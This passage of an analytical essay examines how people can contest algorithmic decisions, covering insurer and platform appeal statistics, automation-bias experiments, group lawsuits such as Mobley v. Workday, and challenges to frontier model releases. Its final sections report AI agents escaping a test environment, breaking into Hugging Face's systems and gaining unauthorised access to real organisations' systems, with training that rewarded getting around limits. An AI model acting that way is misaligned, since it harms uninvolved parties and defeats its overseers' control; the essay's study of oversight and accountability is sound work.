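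Finding the error rate requires examining a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. HHS OIG did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, using 250 refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the records already supported the request.

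Combining this estimate with the 2024 appeal figures illustrates why a reversal rate doesn't show what share of errors appeals correct. The numbers are only rough, because the years differ and Medicare has since tightened the rules on insurers' criteria. Of every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, and patients and doctors appealed 115 and won 93. If all 93 successes came from the 130 wrong refusals, appeals corrected 71% of the errors. If half of the successes came from refusals that were right until the doctor sent more records, appeals corrected only 36%, with the same reversal rate.

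The inspector general nevertheless treats the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities as a warning about the refusals that nobody appealed. That is reasonable, because insurers that reverse nearly every appealed refusal probably also refused some equally good requests from people who did not appeal. Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation (43%) and long-term care hospitals (36%), according to ASHE, an American association of hospital engineers, which cites the inspector general's companion report.

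### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Appeals against online platforms are far more numerous, and software makes most of the original decisions. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform for free about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, usually for free.

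Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged internally since the Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, of which 39.1% led to a reversal. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These rates don't show which company is most accurate, because YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, receive more weak complaints, or be less willing to admit errors, since each platform judges its own decisions.

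TikTok's figures show that an accuracy rate and a reversal rate can suggest very different numbers of mistakes. The company removed about 112 million items in the same half-year, and its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to *TikTok*, from the trade news site Global Dating Insights. TikTok said that later checks had confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. That would leave roughly 2.5 million mistakes, but TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7 million cases. The two rates measure different things, and some of the complaints may have concerned other kinds of decision, such as leaving a reported video online.

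The method of checking may explain part of the difference. TikTok's transparency report for September 2023 described the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked (TikTok, 2023). If a company calculates its error rate by dividing reversed removals by all removals, every removal that nobody appeals counts as correct, so making appeals harder would improve its measured accuracy.

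Platforms can weaken appeals in small ways. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree or to send evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the driver from the earlier sections could only press a button marked "appeal", the reviewer would see the same four detours and still not know about the closed bridge. Platforms may also suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. They did so 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, almost always at YouTube. Some rule against abuse is necessary at this volume, but users who fear a suspension may not appeal a wrong decision.

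### When the platform does not answer

Users take very few disputes outside the platform. The same tally lists 14,989 out-of-court disputes in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. Many users have never heard of the dispute bodies. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, a staff member at one of them recalls that most people in the EU did not know the bodies existed when they opened in 2024. Letting an association or a union challenge many decisions together would help people who would never appeal alone.

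The bodies decided 85.5% of the disputes in the tally against the platform, but figures from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, suggest that default decisions help explain this high rate. The Centre covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, it found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as decisions against the platform would raise that to 88%.

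Defaults are most common in disputes over account suspensions, which most resemble the driver's case. More than 5,000 eligible users asked the Centre to review a suspended account, but the platforms sent enough information for it to review fewer than 150 of these cases. It overturned 35% of those suspensions, a lower rate than for posts. The Centre says that platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the content or send only the text of the user's profile. Users who win by default very often do not get their accounts back, because the dispute bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms.

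The multiplication must therefore also include the share of successful appeals that the decision-maker carries out. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. The disputed content ended up as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta's platforms. If the invented benefits agency carried out rulings at Meta's rate, its 400 successful appeals would produce about 52 corrections, roughly 1% of the 5,000 errors.

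Users sometimes get a quick correction before any ruling. When User Rights receives a complaint, it forwards the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms conceded at this point in 35.8% of completed cases, although one platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in around 2%. Eder and colleagues have an interest in showing that the system works, and three of them are at Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, but the poor figures for Meta do not make the system look good.

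### How well people check a machine

Whether an appeal corrects a wrong decision also depends on the reviewer. Data protection law calls for a reviewer with real authority to overrule the software, but someone with that authority may still defer to its decision.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from agencies to front-line workers. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works.

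Later experiments support his doubt about the reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given the faulty advice scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The sample is small, but these doctors had just been taught that such systems make mistakes.

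Human reviewers can adopt a program's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates of different races with equally good CVs. Participants chose each group equally often when they worked alone or with a neutral program. When the program favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

The design of the reviewer's job seems to matter more than paying for good results. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. People who had to correct any suggestion they rejected accepted more wrong ones. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Many companies unintentionally create the same incentive when they ask a support agent to write a paragraph to reopen an account but only click once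 to leave it closed.

All of these people saw the machine's answer while making up their own minds. A reviewer on appeal can still make a mistake but is in a better position, because someone has told them that the answer is wrong and why. So these experiments are stronger evidence against having a person sign off every decision than against an appeal in which the driver can send a photograph of the closed bridge.

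### Lobel's objection

The law professor Orly Lobel goes further than Green. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she argues that lawmakers compare AI with an ideal instead of with the people who would otherwise decide. She says people are often less accurate, less consistent and more biased than a good algorithm, and their bias is harder to detect. In her view, a general right to a human decision can therefore make outcomes worse, and the law should encourage full automation in some fields.

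Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail in an American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Manual review also introduces mistakes. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, 18% of the refused requests to pay for care had met the rules, and most of those refusals came from errors such as staff overlooking a document, or from faulty programming.

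Whether human review reduces errors depends largely on which cases are reviewed. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches 80% of wrongful refusals but also reverses 10% of correct ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would correct 40 mistakes and create 95 new ones, leaving 105 wrong decisions instead of 50. Now suppose that only 100 people appeal, 40 of whom were wrongly refused. The same reviewer would correct 32 mistakes and create 6, leaving 24 wrong decisions. Review works better here because 40% of the people who appealed were wrongly refused, compared with 5% of everyone refused.

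Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally serious. Wrongly approving a scan costs the insurer money, but wrongly refusing one may harm the patient's health, so a medical review might be worthwhile even if it creates more errors than it removes. In a test of whether someone is safe to drive, a wrong approval could be the more harmful error.

The bail study offers a partial reply to Lobel. The remaining 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it, so an organisation that measured its reviewers could choose and train them better. A reviewer on appeal may also have facts that the software never received, in which case the software's average accuracy is irrelevant. The argument from dignity applies whatever the error rate. Lobel's objection is strongest against reviewers who overrule an accurate system on a hunch, without new information, and a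 right to contest does not require an organisation to allow that.

### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Some organisations offer appeals partly in the hope that people will accept bad news more readily. Experiments give mixed support for this.

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against a social media platform's moderation decisions in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants see the decision as fairer, see the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, many participants also objected to the use of automation and the aim of moderating content, which a form about one post could not settle.

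Two later studies were more encouraging. In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), people choosing between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They thought a human review in which they could take part was the fairest, and one reason they gave was that it seemed most likely to end in their favour. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

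The difference may arise because participants in the loan study read about a procedure, whereas those in the Facebook experiment had to write an appeal to a company many of them already distrusted. Appeals Centre Europe says it receives messages every week from users frustrated by default decisions, so an appeals process can lose people's goodwill once they use it. A process that people find fair can also leave most errors in place, and a company that judged its appeals by satisfaction surveys would miss the people who never appealed.

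### Reviewers with AI assistance

If more people appealed, platforms would need more reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 would take about 8,400 full-time reviewers. If users had appealed all 112 million of TikTok's removals, TikTok alone would have needed about 21,000. The DSA does not let platforms decide complaints by software alone, so the obvious way to save time is to give reviewers software that helps them.

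There is less evidence on appeals and review than on advice given before a decision. The best-known example is Insight, a program the US Social Security Administration built to check draft rulings on disability claims. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes how it flags likely errors, such as a ruling that contradicts itself, and leaves the decision to the adjudicator. A flag prompts the adjudicator to check the ruling again, whereas a recommendation to uphold or reverse could lead them to stop checking, as the doctors in Pakistan did too often.

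Software could also search the refusals that nobody appealed for known errors, such as the one about the closed bridge. This would find wrong refusals even when few people appeal, which better reviewers cannot do. But it would find only errors that someone has already reported, so the company would still need to check a random sample of the rest by hand, as the inspector general did with 250 refusals.

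## Can groups contest a whole system instead of one decision?

Even a perfect appeals process would leave much of a system unchanged. If the ride-hailing company reopened every account that its software had closed by mistake, it would still treat detours as a sign of fraud, train the software on the trips it had picked, and close accounts after the number of flags it had chosen. These choices of target, data and threshold affect every driver, and a reviewer handling one account can't change them or question whether software should be closing accounts at all.

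Some harms are also spread too thinly for any one person to prove. Suppose 100,000 people over 40 apply for jobs through software that ranks CVs. Employers interview 4% of them, but would have interviewed 5% without the software, so 1,000 people missed an interview because of it. But 96,000 people were rejected, and each has only about a 1% chance of being one of those 1,000. Nobody could win an individual appeal on those odds. The pattern appears only when someone compares the whole group with younger applicants.

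Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, write that one person's data can affect other people. Someone who sends a DNA sample to a company, for example, also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. *Position* (2025), which argues for collective governance of AI, says that rights to an explanation or to contest a decision mostly entitle individuals to correct or clarify a system's outputs. These rights therefore fit such cases badly.

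### Forty-three disputes

People challenge whole systems, with or without a legal right to. To find out how these disputes go, Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike". They added cases from news reports and two earlier studies, which gave them 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and online arguments. They stopped at 43 cases, when they were learning nothing new from further ones.

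One researcher coded all 43 cases from press reports, official statements and legal documents, recording who challenged whom, over what, how and with what result. Two others each coded half of the cases and compared their results with the first researcher's. The three disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed a source, and settled the differences by collecting more evidence.

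Affected individuals usually complain or sue over a particular output that harmed them. Public-interest groups challenge harms that are hard to trace to one victim, such as those from facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Unions, professional bodies and employees often act before anyone has suffered harm. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Regulators, who normally hold power, count as challengers when they cannot enforce their own decisions. Disputes over one bad output often widen to include the design of the system and the practices of the institution that uses it.

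Affected people acted without a group, a union or a regulator in only two of the 43 cases. A customer who sued McDonald's over voice recordings at its drive-throughs got nothing, and a passenger won compensation after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed them about a refund.

### What organisations do when people challenge them

The table gives an example of each of the six responses that Pi and colleagues identified.

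| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity that answered for its own actions | A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay |
| Denying or playing down harm | Officials in Arkansas stressed that a care algorithm had raised some people's hours, though it had cut those of nearly half | The state replaced the algorithm in 2019 after losing in court, and agreed in 2023 to pay damages |
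| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it is based in New York | A court rejected the argument |
| Justifying the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false face match led officers to arrest a pregnant woman | A judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit, but the case contributed to changes in police policy |
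| Avoiding scrutiny | Non-disclosure agreements stopped officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre | Residents campaigned, and the town removed data centres from its permitted land uses |
| Conceding little, or late | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and kept up the practice in the meantime | The dispute continues |

Most of these defences eventually failed, but challengers still had to spend time and money proving harm or arguing points of law. Delays can also continue after a victory, as they did for the disabled people in Idaho whose state agreed in 2017 to replace its budget tool.

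Five factors recur in the disputes that made progress: tangible harm that people can trace to a particular organisation, a coalition that the public notices, a cheap alternative that the organisation could use instead of the system, a court or regulator that can enforce a decision, and good framing. Groups can, for example, connect single incidents to a pattern, or argue about fair procedure when the organisation won't reveal how its software works.

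According to Pi and colleagues, strength in one factor does not make up for the lack of another. They compare the authors who sued the AI company Anthropic for training on pirated books with the campaigners who complained about Clearview in Europe. Both groups had well-documented harms and active coalitions. The authors had a US court to enforce their claims and obtained a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. Four European data protection authorities fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has no base in the EU and has largely avoided paying.

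The evidence has limits, some of which Pi and colleagues acknowledge. They worked from public sources, so they missed disputes and internal changes that were never made public. They chose cases for variety, so the share of cases with a given outcome can't be generalised to AI disputes as a whole. They also drew the five factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, and nobody has yet tested whether the factors predict the result of a new dispute. The coding is also inconsistent in at least one case, a wage dispute at McDonald's that a table records as compensated within a year while the case summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

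### The A-level algorithm and the pause letter

In August 2020, after the pandemic cancelled A-level exams in England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set the grades that decide university places. It adjusted teachers' assessments, partly based on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades, and state schools fared worst. An individual appeal could have corrected a clerical error, but it could not have changed the decision to judge pupils by how earlier pupils at their school had done. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) describes protesters carrying signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me".

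Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the system "robust". Within days, after protests and threats of legal action, the government dropped it and reinstated the teachers' grades. All the conditions that help such a challenge were present. Hundreds of thousands of people had written evidence of the harm, everyone knew who had caused it, and the teachers' grades were already on file. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital just as quickly dropped an algorithm that had left front-line doctors out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccines, because managers could draw up the list themselves.

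The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter started a worldwide debate about regulation, but no pause followed. Pi and colleagues group it with the campaigns against the São Paulo metro's cameras and against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In all three, the challengers were visible and organised, but most of the harm had yet to happen. Their demands also threatened something the other side considered essential, which for the pause letter was the commercial direction of the whole industry.

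Future harm does not seem to be the decisive obstacle, though, because other cases in the same collection succeeded before any damage was done. In 2019, a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco's Board of Supervisors to ban the city's own use of facial recognition, by eight votes to one. The residents of Peculiar stopped their data centre before anyone built it. These campaigners could go to an elected body with the power to refuse. The signatories of the pause letter had no such body to go to and addressed the developers, who were free not to reply. Such wins can still erode. In San Francisco, voters weakened the oversight rules in 2024, and a lawsuit accused the police of evading the ban by having others run the searches.

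Pi and colleagues suggest that when harm has not yet happened and core interests are at stake, challengers may achieve more by first collecting evidence and securing procedural safeguards. They cite a proposal for campaigners to coordinate their freedom-of-information requests. However, freedom-of-information laws give access to government files, which mostly do not contain private developers' plans.

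### What it takes to contest a company

AI companies have asked the public for advice. Anthropic, for example, recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot, Claude. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) object that in such exercises the company picks the question and decides whether to act on the answer. Polls also measure what most people want, so they may miss a threat that falls mainly on a minority. Cohen and Suzor therefore argue that outsiders need ways to collectively challenge a company's decisions, and they name three conditions for this.

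To contest a whole system, people must first be able to organise. The "free the nipple" campaign against social media platforms' nudity rules suggests that organised groups can achieve a little without an official route. Campaigners used petitions, protests, virtual sit-ins and sympathetic celebrities, and won small changes to the rules. Less famous causes would have struggled to do the same, and companies tend to listen more to groups that bring in revenue. Class actions help little because they require an existing legal wrong and often a concrete injury. Cohen and Suzor would give groups a formal role in negotiating the rules, and would admit them by objective criteria instead of by invitation.

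The next condition is a separation of powers within and around the company, so that no single body both makes decisions and judges them. OpenAI appeared to have this in 2023, when a non-profit's board oversaw its profit-making business to protect the company's public mission. That November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign and investors pressed for his return. He was soon reinstated, and most of the board left. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust".

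Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave staff and investors clear and persuasive reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary. They partly blame the structure, because a body that can simply remove the other side has no formal incentive to explain itself. In the end, the board had to answer only to people with financial or professional leverage over the company. The public, whose interest the board was there to protect, had no part in the dispute.

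Cohen and Suzor would prefer many partly independent bodies that check one another, such as safety auditors with a duty to report wrongdoing, and customers who write conditions into their contracts. Such bodies need protection from dismissal. Google dissolved its AI ethics board in 2019 after employees objected to some of its members, and has not replaced it. Cohen and Suzor admit that nobody has a proven design for applying the separation of powers to companies.

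To contest a whole system, groups also need information that the company does not control. Since 2018, several platforms have published archives of the political adverts they carry. These are useful, but the platforms decide what goes into them, and there is evidence that those choices have steered what journalists cover at elections. Platforms have also blocked researchers who tried to gather their own data. An archive can therefore make a company more transparent while outsiders still depend on what it chooses to disclose. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent auditors who publish their reports, public databases where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request information from companies in the public interest. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers conditional access to data from large platforms.

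### A right that belongs to a group

Laws on data and AI have begun to mention affected groups, but mostly as people to consult. Under the GDPR, an organisation that assesses the impact of risky data processing is supposed to seek their views. California's draft rules of November 2024 said that a business's risk assessment "may" involve consumer groups. In either case, a company can hear a group's objections and proceed without changing its plans.

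Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to treat these groups as holders of rights, including several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. They mean a right to challenge the outputs of a system in use and have that challenge meaningfully affect its design or whether it stays in use. Groups could also pool their members' existing individual rights. A drivers' union, for instance, could obtain explanations for 500 closed accounts, find that 90 of them involved the same closed bridge, and demand a change to the detour detector rather than a separate remedy for each account.

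Such a right raises the question of who speaks for the group. Drivers with high ratings may be glad that the company removes those with low ones. Some groups exist only inside the software, such as people whose trips take longer than a program expects, and their members cannot find one another. A group also needs lawyers and statisticians. In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski examined several recent laws and official guidelines and concluded that none gives affected people adequate access to the transparency and expertise they would need. She and Malgieri regard participation as a necessary part of accountability, but one that cannot work without the other parts, such as regulators.

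### When several companies share the system

A group also has to know whom to challenge. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third use it on people, so responsibility is spread along a supply chain, an example of the "problem of many hands". Balayn and colleagues ask who in such a chain is responsible for answering a challenge, and whether communities could contest harms that arise earlier in it, such as poor working conditions or the misuse of personal data.

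*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American court test of whether groups can contest a whole system. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He argues that its screening tools disadvantage people like him, for example by treating employment gaps as a warning sign, which can count against people who have been ill.

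Suing the supplier makes sense when a harm is spread thinly across many employers. Each employer sees only its own rejections, but all 100 rejections involved the supplier's product. Workday replies that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools look only at qualifications. In 2024 the court held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers, meaning a company to which they had delegated part of their hiring.

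In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead as a collective action, which people must sign up to join. Anyone who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 when aged 40 or over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Winston Cooks. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused most of Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She let applicants from other states use California's anti-discrimination law because they allege that Workday built and ran the tools from its California headquarters, as the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

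The dispute has since turned to whether the applicants may act as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said the lawsuit concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer switches on and configures for itself. It also said there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective.

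If employers set up Workday's tools in very different ways, there may be no single system for 15,000 people to contest, and each would have to investigate a different employer. If the tools rank people in much the same way everywhere, splitting up the case would hide the pattern needed to prove it. Applicants can't find out which is true, because only Workday and its customers know which features processed which applications. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that members of the collective would have to sue one by one if Workday succeeds in splitting up the case, and gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

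Legislators can also hold the deployer responsible. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using their AI as a defense to a discrimination claim. A rejected applicant is best off when the law holds both the employer and the software's supplier responsible, since neither could then shift the blame to the other.

### Accountability or democratic control

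If the applicants beat Workday, they will have made a company answer for discrimination, but they will not have decided whether employers should rank people by software at all. Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) argues that individual accountability is essential, because it encourages better conduct and identifies someone to blame for an injustice, but that it cannot replace democratic control. The paper cites Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone program for detecting benefit fraud, but social workers did not regain the skills and tasks they had lost to automation. Nobody could appeal against that loss because it was not a decision about any individual.

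He proposes two levels of control. The "weak" level would require governments to disclose the AI systems they use, obtain specific legal authority for them, and accept supervision by a body independent of the executive. He models this body on the separate "control" branch of government that the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen proposed and Taiwan partly adopted, which can audit and censure officials. The "strong" level extends to private companies. A national citizens' assembly would decide the purposes for which AI may be used, and bodies drawn from the people affected would make binding rules for fields such as elder care.

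He is right that accountability needs rules from somewhere else. If no norm limits the use of AI, a group has nothing to invoke, like the driver with a hearing but no grounds. Cohen and Suzor similarly say that courts cannot intervene without limits they can apply.

But democratic control does not replace contestation either. Australia's elected government ran Robodebt, and legislation authorised SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector. A citizens' assembly could overlook a minority just as a parliament can. It would also have power over companies, so people would need a way to hold it to account. Bogiatzis-Gibbons partly addresses this by suggesting oversight that would let groups contest their exclusion from rule-making bodies.

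His strong control would cover what people may use AI for, and sometimes how a particular workplace uses it, but generally not which systems a company may build. He argues that the public could hardly police production, because many kinds of model take only coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection to build. But he also observes in the same article that large language models need so much computing power that they favour a market of a few big firms. His reason for not controlling production therefore mostly doesn't apply to those models.

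## What changes when the disputed decision is to train or release a frontier model?

Suppose an agency refuses a man's disability claim, and a frontier developer starts training a model it hopes to release. The man gets a letter with a reason and a deadline for appealing, but nobody gets a letter about the model.

| | Refusing a benefit | Training or releasing a frontier model | Tools for individual challenges |
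|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | One named claimant | Possibly anyone, including people who never use the model | Notice and standing need changing |
| Has harm happened? | Yes, the man has no payment | Before release, usually only a forecast exists | Proof of harm fails; evidence that justifies a review carries over |
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly, by paying arrears | A developer can stop training or withdraw access, but cannot recall published weights | Remand carries over until the developer publishes the weights, then fails |
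| What standard applies? | The benefits statute | Mostly the developer's own policy | Holding the decision-maker to its own rules carries over; statutory grounds are scarce |
| Who holds the evidence? | The agency, though the man knows his own condition | The developer holds nearly all of it | Decision records carry over; requests for one's own data fail |
| How long may a review take? | Weeks or months | Sometimes only days | Timing needs changing |
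| When does the decision happen? | On the date of the letter | Across many choices over months or years | The starting point needs changing |

### Who is affected, and what they could prove

The claimant has standing because the decision is about him, but a model can harm people who have no dealings with its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the tests. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief on the incident by the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that AI failures can cross company and national borders.

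After an accident like this, the individual tools work fairly well, because Hugging Face is easy to identify and can show what it lost. Before an accident, the people a model might harm could include everyone. Giving them all standing would let anybody challenge any model, so a forum would need a way to choose who speaks for them. The criteria Cohen and Suzor propose for admitting groups to negotiations with platforms would be a starting point.

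The claimant can prove his loss with a bank statement, but someone who objects to a planned release usually has only a forecast. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% and a critic puts it at 10%. If the developer releases the model and nothing happens, the critic may still have been right, because at a 10% risk nine releases in ten end without an accident. The chance of ten equally risky releases without an accident would be 90% on the developer's estimate and 35% on the critic's, so even that record would favour the developer's estimate by less than three to one.

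According to UN India's *AI explained*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma": governments want reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have enough. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control over AI nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

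Huang and Grote's test for individual decisions fits better here than requiring proof of harm, which would rule out nearly every challenge made before release, or accepting any forecast, which could block every model. A critic would need enough evidence for a forum to start a review, such as a description of a plausible danger that the developer's tests had missed, but not enough to settle the result.

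### What the developer can undo

A benefits agency that loses an appeal can pay the arrears, and a developer can also reverse some of its choices. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run it. A company that keeps a released model on its own servers can also withdraw access. None of these steps returns the private data that the agents took from Hugging Face.

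### Whose standard, and whose evidence?

A tribunal can compare a refusal of benefits with the statute, which lists who qualifies. Developers have some legal duties, such as those the EU has imposed on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but they set many of the standards for training and release themselves. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's policy, which sets capability thresholds and calls for risk reports and executive approval.

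Freiesleben and colleagues' method of holding a bank to its own lending standard also works for frontier developers. If a developer's policy requires a test before release and the developer skipped it, a critic can point that out without proving that the model is dangerous. But the method can't help a critic who thinks the policy's threshold is too high, and the developer can rewrite its policy.

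Civil liability law offers an outside standard, which is whether the company took reasonable care. The UN panel accepts that liability can make companies pay for unsafe activity, but says it is hard to prove causation, decide what counts as reasonable care for advanced AI, and cover losses too large for one firm. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats an ordinary failure of security and oversight as a mystery about the model. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, and that liability for corporate misconduct is already reason enough to act.

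They are persuasive about the break-in, where there is a victim and a company whose conduct a court can examine. The panel also concedes in its press release that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity basics. Liability is less useful to someone who objects to a model that hasn't yet hurt anybody, because there is no loss to claim for.

Evidence is the most one-sided of the seven points. The disabled man knows his own condition better than the agency does, but a critic of a frontier model knows little about its training data, test results or past accidents unless the developer publishes them. For example, outsiders depended on Anthropic's decision to search about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised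 access to real organisations' systems.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Such records could reveal security weaknesses, so a forum might have to read parts of them in private, as the CJEU requires when a credit agency claims a trade secret.

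### Which decision?

The man's refusal happened on a specific date, but a developer's decision is harder to date because a model usually passes through several stages and the company makes choices at each one.

First, the developer chooses the data and the training environments, which are practice tasks on which the model earns a score. A badly designed task can reward cheating. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the habit of getting around technical limits, and that this may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. An engineer who chooses or approves such a task helps make an important decision, even though it isn't usually called a training decision.

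The next stage is scaling up, when the company commits far more computing power, possibly long before it trains a particular model. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with contracts of that size has a strong reason to keep training, whatever a reviewer later recommends about one model.

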